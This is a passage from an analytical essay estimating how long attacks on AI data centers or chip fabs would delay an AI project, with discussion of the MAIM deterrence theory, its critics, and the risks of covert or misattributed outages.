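Finding other chips to continue the run is much harder than saving its progress. A typical cloud service handles many small, mostly unrelated requests, so an operator can spread them over any free servers. Serving a finished AI model is somewhat similar, since each copy runs on a limited number of chips.

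In most large training runs, thousands of accelerators work on the same model and have to combine their results after every step, typically every few seconds. This requires very fast connections, and one slow chip or link can hold up all the others. Ten thousand idle accelerators spread over fifty cities are therefore a poor replacement for ten thousand in one building.

A training run can still continue on fewer chips. Suppose a company plans to train a model for 90 days on 100,000 accelerators and loses the site on day 60. If it can find only 25,000 equivalent chips, the remaining 30 days of training will take 120 days, and the model will be 90 days late. With 50,000 chips, it will be 30 days late. These figures leave out the time to set up the new cluster. The company might also prefer to stop training early and accept a weaker model.

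Training across several sites makes this less of a problem. Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers in 2023, and Microsoft has since built a dedicated network to link its large AI sites. A run spread over four equal sites could lose one and continue at about three-quarters of its speed, if its engineers had prepared for the loss. But many developers still depend heavily on a few very large sites.

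Spare accelerators are also scarce. After the Gulf strikes, AWS customers could move to other regions because those regions had spare capacity. Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for AI is. A developer that lost a large training site might find no spare capacity elsewhere.

### How long does it take to build a replacement?

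The fastest well-known build is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in 122 days in 2024 and doubled that number in another 92. It saved time by using an empty factory, and it brought in mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power.

Larger sites take longer to build. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the first AI data centers to reach one gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. None had reached that size yet.

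Power equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. In mid-2025, the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Large gas turbines were also sold out years ahead.

A transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, more than seven times as long as xAI took to install its first 100,000 GPUs. The fastest builders avoid this wait by ordering equipment long before they need it, reusing existing grid connections or generating power on site. After an accident, a company building several data centers could redirect equipment from one of them, though this would delay that project. A company with only one site would not have this option.

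Rebuilding on a damaged site should usually be quicker than building on a new one, because the operator already has the land, the permits and often a grid connection. If the building is mostly sound, recovery would probably take weeks to months, as it did in Daejeon. Replacing a destroyed gigawatt-scale site would more likely take one to three years. A company with suitable equipment already on order might do it in less than a year, especially if it could put the chips in another building.

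### Are cloud data centers a good guide to AI sites?

The evidence on physical repairs applies fairly well to AI data centers. They have buildings, power systems and cooling like other data centers, and water or smoke would damage their servers in much the same way. But their racks use far more power. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators uses roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as a typical rack of ordinary servers, and needs liquid cooling. Repairs to these systems may take longer than they did in Daejeon, and an operator can't move the racks into just any empty server room.

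An AI company with copies of its model in several regions could probably redirect users about as quickly as Careem moved its services, though it might have to limit usage. Careem's overnight move is a poor precedent for a large training run, which needs a large block of linked accelerators as well as a backup.

Data loss should be a smaller problem for AI developers than for the Gulf customers or the South Korean government. Thousands of organizations had files in those data centers, and each needed its own backup. A single developer can store its most important checkpoints in several places, and has a strong financial reason to do so.

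The Gulf case is the least informative about how long it takes to replace lost accelerators, because it is unclear how many AI chips were in the damaged data centers. Amazon doesn't usually disclose even how many data centers it has, according to Chan. None of the three cases is known to have involved the loss of a large AI training cluster.

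## Would losing chip supply delay an AI project more than losing data centers?

Losing chip supply would delay an AI project more than losing data centers only if chip production stayed down for most of a year or longer. The damage from losing data centers is greatest on the first day and gradually shrinks as new chips arrive. Losing chip supply has almost no effect at first, but the effect gets worse every month until the fabs recover.

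### Why strategists compare the two

The comparison matters for a theory of deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country came close to building superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than risk being dominated, and that the threat of sabotage could persuade governments to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back.

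TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same argument more briefly, suggesting that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if China were about to develop superintelligence first.

*Slowing Moore's Law*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote years before the AI boom, argues that progress in computing depends on a few extremely expensive fabs, so governments could slow it.

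Both ideas have since entered mainstream policy debate. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) warn that America's dependence on Taiwanese chips could give China an extra reason to move against the island. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers a surprise Chinese lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. He recommends that the US government study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military force could prevent such a lead.

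Whether such threats are credible depends partly on how much delay an attack would cause. Until recently, nobody had published a detailed estimate.

### What the strike study found

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) starts from the amount of effective compute, counting both chips and algorithms, that a developer would need to train a superintelligent model, then projects how much compute the United States and China will have. The growth rate comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, and the division between countries and sites comes mostly from Epoch AI's data. In this projection, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% to 9%, assuming the United States closes some of the routes by which China gets American chips.

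Algorithms improve too, at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. The study then removes some of the compute and measures how much later each country reaches the target.

Losing data centers alone makes little difference. Even if a country loses 90% of its compute, most of the effect soon fades, because the chips added each year provide more compute than those added the year before. In this scenario, the study assumes that the country keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the cost.

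Losing the supply of new chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long as losing data centers does. Most of the compute that a project will use in a few years does not exist yet, so a cut in production removes far more of it. But this effect fades as the project gets closer to its goal, because by the time there is strong evidence that superintelligence is near, most of the chips needed to reach it are already in data centers.

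Losing chip supply and data centers at once doesn't raise the peak delay much, but it keeps the delay high for longer, because a country that has lost its data centers needs new chips to replace them. The longest delays come from a campaign that also destroys 90% of the new compute each month.

In these scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The study's rough summary is a delay of one to five years, after which a country determined to continue would succeed anyway.

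### Does simpler arithmetic agree?

The study depends on forecasts of AI progress that could easily be wrong. The installed-compute model used earlier to estimate delays from lost chips needs far fewer assumptions. The table applies it to a permanent 90% loss of existing compute, new chip output, or both, assuming compute doubles every 12 months.

| Time since the loss | Delay from losing data centers | Delay from losing chip output | Delay from losing both |
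|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 months | None | 40 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 5 months | 40 months |
| 1 year | 10 months | 10 months | 40 months |
| 2 years | 4 months | 19 months | 40 months |
| 3 years | 2 months | 27 months | 40 months |

Losing chip supply and losing data centers cause equal delays after exactly one doubling of compute, as long as both losses are the same percentage. For example, if data centers start with 100 units of compute and should receive another 100 over the year, losing 90% of either the original units or the new ones leaves 110 units instead of 200. If compute doubles every nine months, the crossover comes after nine months.

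In practice it would come somewhat later, because chips already on their way to data centers would continue to arrive.

So the study's main pattern follows from exponential growth, not from its assumptions about algorithms or superintelligence. Even the tenfold difference looks plausible for a project two to three years from its goal, since the ratio between the two delays in the table passes ten during the third year. For a project six months from its goal, losing data centers is much worse than losing chip supply.

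How long the delays would last is less certain, because better algorithms would shorten them. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* describes simulations in which an AI company loses nine-tenths of its research compute and then gets no more. Progress is about six times slower than if the company had kept its chips but added no more, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Six months of work would therefore take three years, a delay of two and a half years, which is within the strike study's three-year maximum.

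A year of work would take six years, which does not fit, probably because new chips keep arriving in most of the study's scenarios, while the simulated company never gets any. A comment under the simulations, apparently by the strike study's author, covers a more severe case in which the leading company loses 90% of its present and future compute and the supply chain is attacked too. In that case, an early attack causes a delay of about seven and a half years, while an attack just before training would have finished causes a delay of six months.

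Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a much rougher estimate, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. That lead is shorter than most of the other figures, but it applies to two countries that quickly pick up each other's ideas. A project that suddenly lost nine-tenths of its chips would probably fall further behind, because it would also have to abandon experiments and reorganize its work.

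### What if the fabs come back?

The study's longest delays depend on its assumption that destroying the leading fabs and packaging plants would remove more than 90% of future compute permanently, or at least for years. This is realistic for a fab that has to be rebuilt from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years as the typical time to build one, the same range as TSMC's figures.

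But nearly all the recorded outages were partial and temporary, and a temporary outage has a much smaller effect. In the example above, losing 90% of chip output for a full year means 90 fewer units of compute, the same as losing 90% of the data centers. Losing 90% of output for three months means only 17 fewer units. Compute is then 2.7 months behind schedule when production resumes and 1.3 months behind a year later.

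Even this assumes that nearly the whole industry stops at once. If a plant that made a fifth of the world's AI chips lost as much output as Renesas did in 2021, the delay would be about ten days. Past accidents therefore don't support the idea that ordinary fab outages could delay an AI project for years. Only a war or something comparable could remove enough production for long enough to cause such a delay.

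A blockade of Taiwan might leave every fab undamaged and still cut off most of the world's advanced chips, so the delay would depend almost entirely on how long the blockade lasted. Fabs that ran short of power or chemicals would also need time to restart afterward.

The study may, however, be too optimistic about data centers. New chips can only make up for the lost ones if there are data centers to house them. A country that had lost 90% of its data centers would be severely short of buildings, power connections and cooling. The largest sites could take years to replace, so many of the new chips might sit in warehouses. The study acknowledges that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that might be attacked again, but assumes that the government would step in.

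If new chips stood idle for the whole first year, the delay from losing data centers would grow from 40 months to 52, because the schedule would have advanced by a year while compute did not grow. This is an extreme case, since builders would already have had other sites under construction. But it shows that the advantage of data centers in the study, their quick recovery, depends on builders being able to work at full speed during a conflict. The Gulf strikes suggest that they can't, at least while fighting continues.

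Losing data centers would cause a shorter delay if the buildings were damaged but the chips survived, as most of the servers did in Daejeon. An AI company would then lose weeks of work rather than the hardware it had accumulated over years.

### How much could pooling make up?

A government that lost much of its compute could redirect what remained to its leading AI project. In the strike study, the government gives that project 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of whatever the country adds later. The company running the project then uses all of this compute for research and development, whereas before the attack it used 37% of its compute to serve customers.

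This nearly cancels the delay from losing both data centers and chip supply. If only chip supply is lost, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had without the loss. In the study's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan alarms the US government into pooling its chips, which speeds up the project China wanted to slow down.

The benefit of pooling depends on how much compute the leading company already had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data center AI chips. If the same range holds within one country, a company that started with 10% and received 90% of the surviving chips would have at least as much compute as before, as long as the country lost no more than 89% of its total. For a company that started with 40%, the limit would be 56%. Pooling will therefore become less useful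 if the leading companies' shares continue to grow.

The study probably underestimates how hard pooling would be. In its calculation, the government pools compute in the same month as the attack. In practice, chips have different owners, are in different cities, and often run software that companies and public services need. Much of the pooled compute might therefore be too scattered for a large training run, though researchers could still use it for small experiments.

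Pooling chips also offsets losses from an attack only if the government would not have pooled them anyway. A state that believed it was in a race for superintelligence might have done so long before the attack.

### Who else would be harmed?

Fabs supply many industries besides AI, so a state that attacked chip supply to slow one AI project would damage much of the world economy, including phone makers, carmakers, and businesses in countries that had no part in the dispute.

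Attacking chip supply would also be a poor way to target a leading AI company, because such companies can outbid other customers. A moderate shortage might leave the target close to its schedule while smaller AI developers and phone makers went without chips.

A data center can also have many unrelated customers, as the Gulf strikes showed, though a site used mainly for training AI models would have fewer. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that anyone who favors mutual sabotage over an unrestrained race should want data centers in remote places, away from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Today's sites don't follow this principle. As he points out, AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack could seem more serious than the attacker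 intended.

Attacking fabs would also put the attacker's own chip supply at risk. The United States depends on Taiwan's fabs, so it has a strong reason to protect them. China would lose less, but according to the strike study, Chinese developers rely heavily on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, and these also come from TSMC.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think this restraint is weakening. For years, many people believed that Taiwan's chip industry protected it, because an invasion would cut off chips that China needed too. American export controls have reduced China's access to the best of those chips, so China would lose less if the supply stopped. They also describe a shrinking window for China to gain from disrupting Taiwan's chip industry, because it would gain less as more production moves abroad. They do not expect the United States to be meaningfully independent of that industry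 before 2030.

They do not predict a war over chips. They think politics will matter most to China's decision about Taiwan, and that China's leaders have good reasons to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about their military's readiness. Chinese leaders may also think the excitement about AGI is exaggerated.

### Is one target more likely to start a war?

Any large attack on AI infrastructure would be extremely dangerous, and it isn't obvious which kind would be worse. Destroying data centers in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own soil. The strike study estimates that a multi-year delay would require hitting dozens of sites, and any government would see that as more than a limited warning.

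A Chinese planner might see attacking Taiwan's fabs as less provocative than attacking data centers in the United States, but it could easily bring America into a war over the island. Delaney notes that once such a war had begun, attacks on the American data centers would seem less unthinkable.

Cyberattacks are not necessarily safe either. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

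Cutting off chips has the greatest effect years before superintelligence, but a government would then have little evidence that the danger was real and would find it hard to justify a war. Once the evidence was strong, the remaining option would be to attack data centers, which would cause a shorter delay.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

The critics of MAIM mostly accept that states will worry about a rival's superintelligence. They doubt that threatening sabotage would produce a stable peace.

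MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes two ways to deter a rival. A state can convince it that an action will fail, or that the punishment will outweigh the gain. MAIM relies mainly on the first, since its basic threat is to ruin the AI project itself. For that to work, sabotage has to make failure close to certain. If a country believes that superintelligence would bring permanent security or global dominance, the prospect of getting it two years late is unlikely to deter it. The threat would then have to include attacks on things other than AI, which would raise the risk of a general war.

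MIRI, an AI safety research institute, published the essay in a series that represents only the views of individual authors. Its author had also taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen it stop either. A few games are weak evidence of how real governments would act, though the results are consistent with the strike study's finding that attacks delay superintelligence without preventing it.

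Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of the important conditions. A nuclear launch is visible, but AI improves gradually, so a country could keep advancing without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Outsiders may not be able to tell how capable a secret project is. Sabotage might also fail, because a developer could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or put its data centers underground.

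They also question the starting assumption that the leading country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others, especially if its rivals could steal its models or keep a working nuclear arsenal.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing a more specific red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. According to MIRI, he expects this process to take months, long enough for other countries to notice and disrupt it. Someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors adds, in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, that governments could adjust such lines over time through official and unofficial talks. Another defender argues that a stolen model would support the theory, because theft narrows the gap between rivals and can itself be a kind of sabotage.

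Delaney also collects counterarguments to the criticism he helped write. One is that vague red lines can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that nobody would shoot. Another is that a state could make its limits clear by starting with minor sabotage and escalating only if the rival continued.

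These replies are fairly convincing about red lines, but less so about the objection that sabotage only buys time. Delay could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer, but the strike study's author doubts that an attack would create good conditions for either. A country that had just lost its data centers would be more likely to move its AI research into protected military facilities and hurry to rebuild. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a project that saved its models and research results before losing its data centers would have a head start in the race that followed.

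Secrecy is another difficulty. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand more openness from each other. AI systems might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, which would protect other secrets. MIRI's essay calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, so it can't use that threat to make the activity visible.

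The essay's alternative is to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of many of them in data centers. Other countries can monitor large factories and buildings far more easily than the abilities of an unfinished model. The drawback is that this would delay the benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers. Unlike destroying the chip supply chain, an agreement to limit production could be reversed and would not require anyone to attack Taiwan.

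Delaney nevertheless takes the possibility of MAIM seriously. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that it would act seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The numbers are personal judgments, but even half that probability would be high for something so dangerous.

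A different approach is to prepare for the risks of advanced AI without trying to control how fast it arrives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defenses against AI-enabled weapons. Greater resilience would also make sabotage less rewarding.

### Could a covert outage matter?

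A secret attack would avoid some of the danger of an open one, because the victim might think it was an accident. But recorded accidents have led to the loss of days to months of output, usually at a single company, so an attack that looked like one would probably cause a similarly small delay. Even the ten-day delay in the example above assumes three months of repairs. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI, so a ten-day delay would hardly affect the race.

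The delay would also start late, because a new wafer takes more than half a year to become working compute. A covert fab outage would therefore do almost nothing to stop a project about to succeed. Damage to a data center takes effect immediately, but a developer with good backups could resume its training run elsewhere if it could find the chips.

Small outages could add up, but a long series of them would not look accidental. It would take nine outages of the size in the example to lose three months of the world's AI chip output, and insurers, customers and intelligence agencies would start looking for a common cause long before the ninth. Responsibility for destroying enough fabs to cause a delay of years would be harder to deny, even if the attacker left no direct evidence, because only a few countries would have both the means and a motive.

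Secrecy also undermines deterrence. An outage that everybody believes is an accident gives the victim no reason to slow down its AI research. The attacker could privately admit responsibility, but it would then lose much of its protection against retaliation. Secrecy makes more sense if the attacker only wants to gain time, though it would not gain much.

Mistaking an accident for sabotage may be the greater danger. If the United States and China had been openly threatening each other's AI projects in 2026, each of that year's fires and explosions at chip plants could have prompted a search for a culprit. Rumors of an attack spread quickly even after TSMC's accidental malware outbreak in 2018.

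Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attacks harder to attribute, because an attacker could use it to imitate another country's methods. Governments would have to decide how much evidence they needed before responding. If they required strong evidence, a saboteur might escape, but with less they could start a conflict over a faulty machine. Starting a conflict by mistake seems much worse than letting a saboteur escape when the fab has lost only a few weeks of production.

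Better investigations would reduce both risks. Chipmakers can keep most outages private. Governments could require them to report major outages confidentially and give independent investigators access to the site. If rival governments agreed in advance to share the main findings, and to wait for them before retaliating, a fire at an important fab would be less likely to turn into an international crisis. These measures would face two objections that are easier to settle before an outage than during one. Companies would resist giving outsiders access to their trade secrets, and a government that suspected an attack might not want to reveal what it knew.
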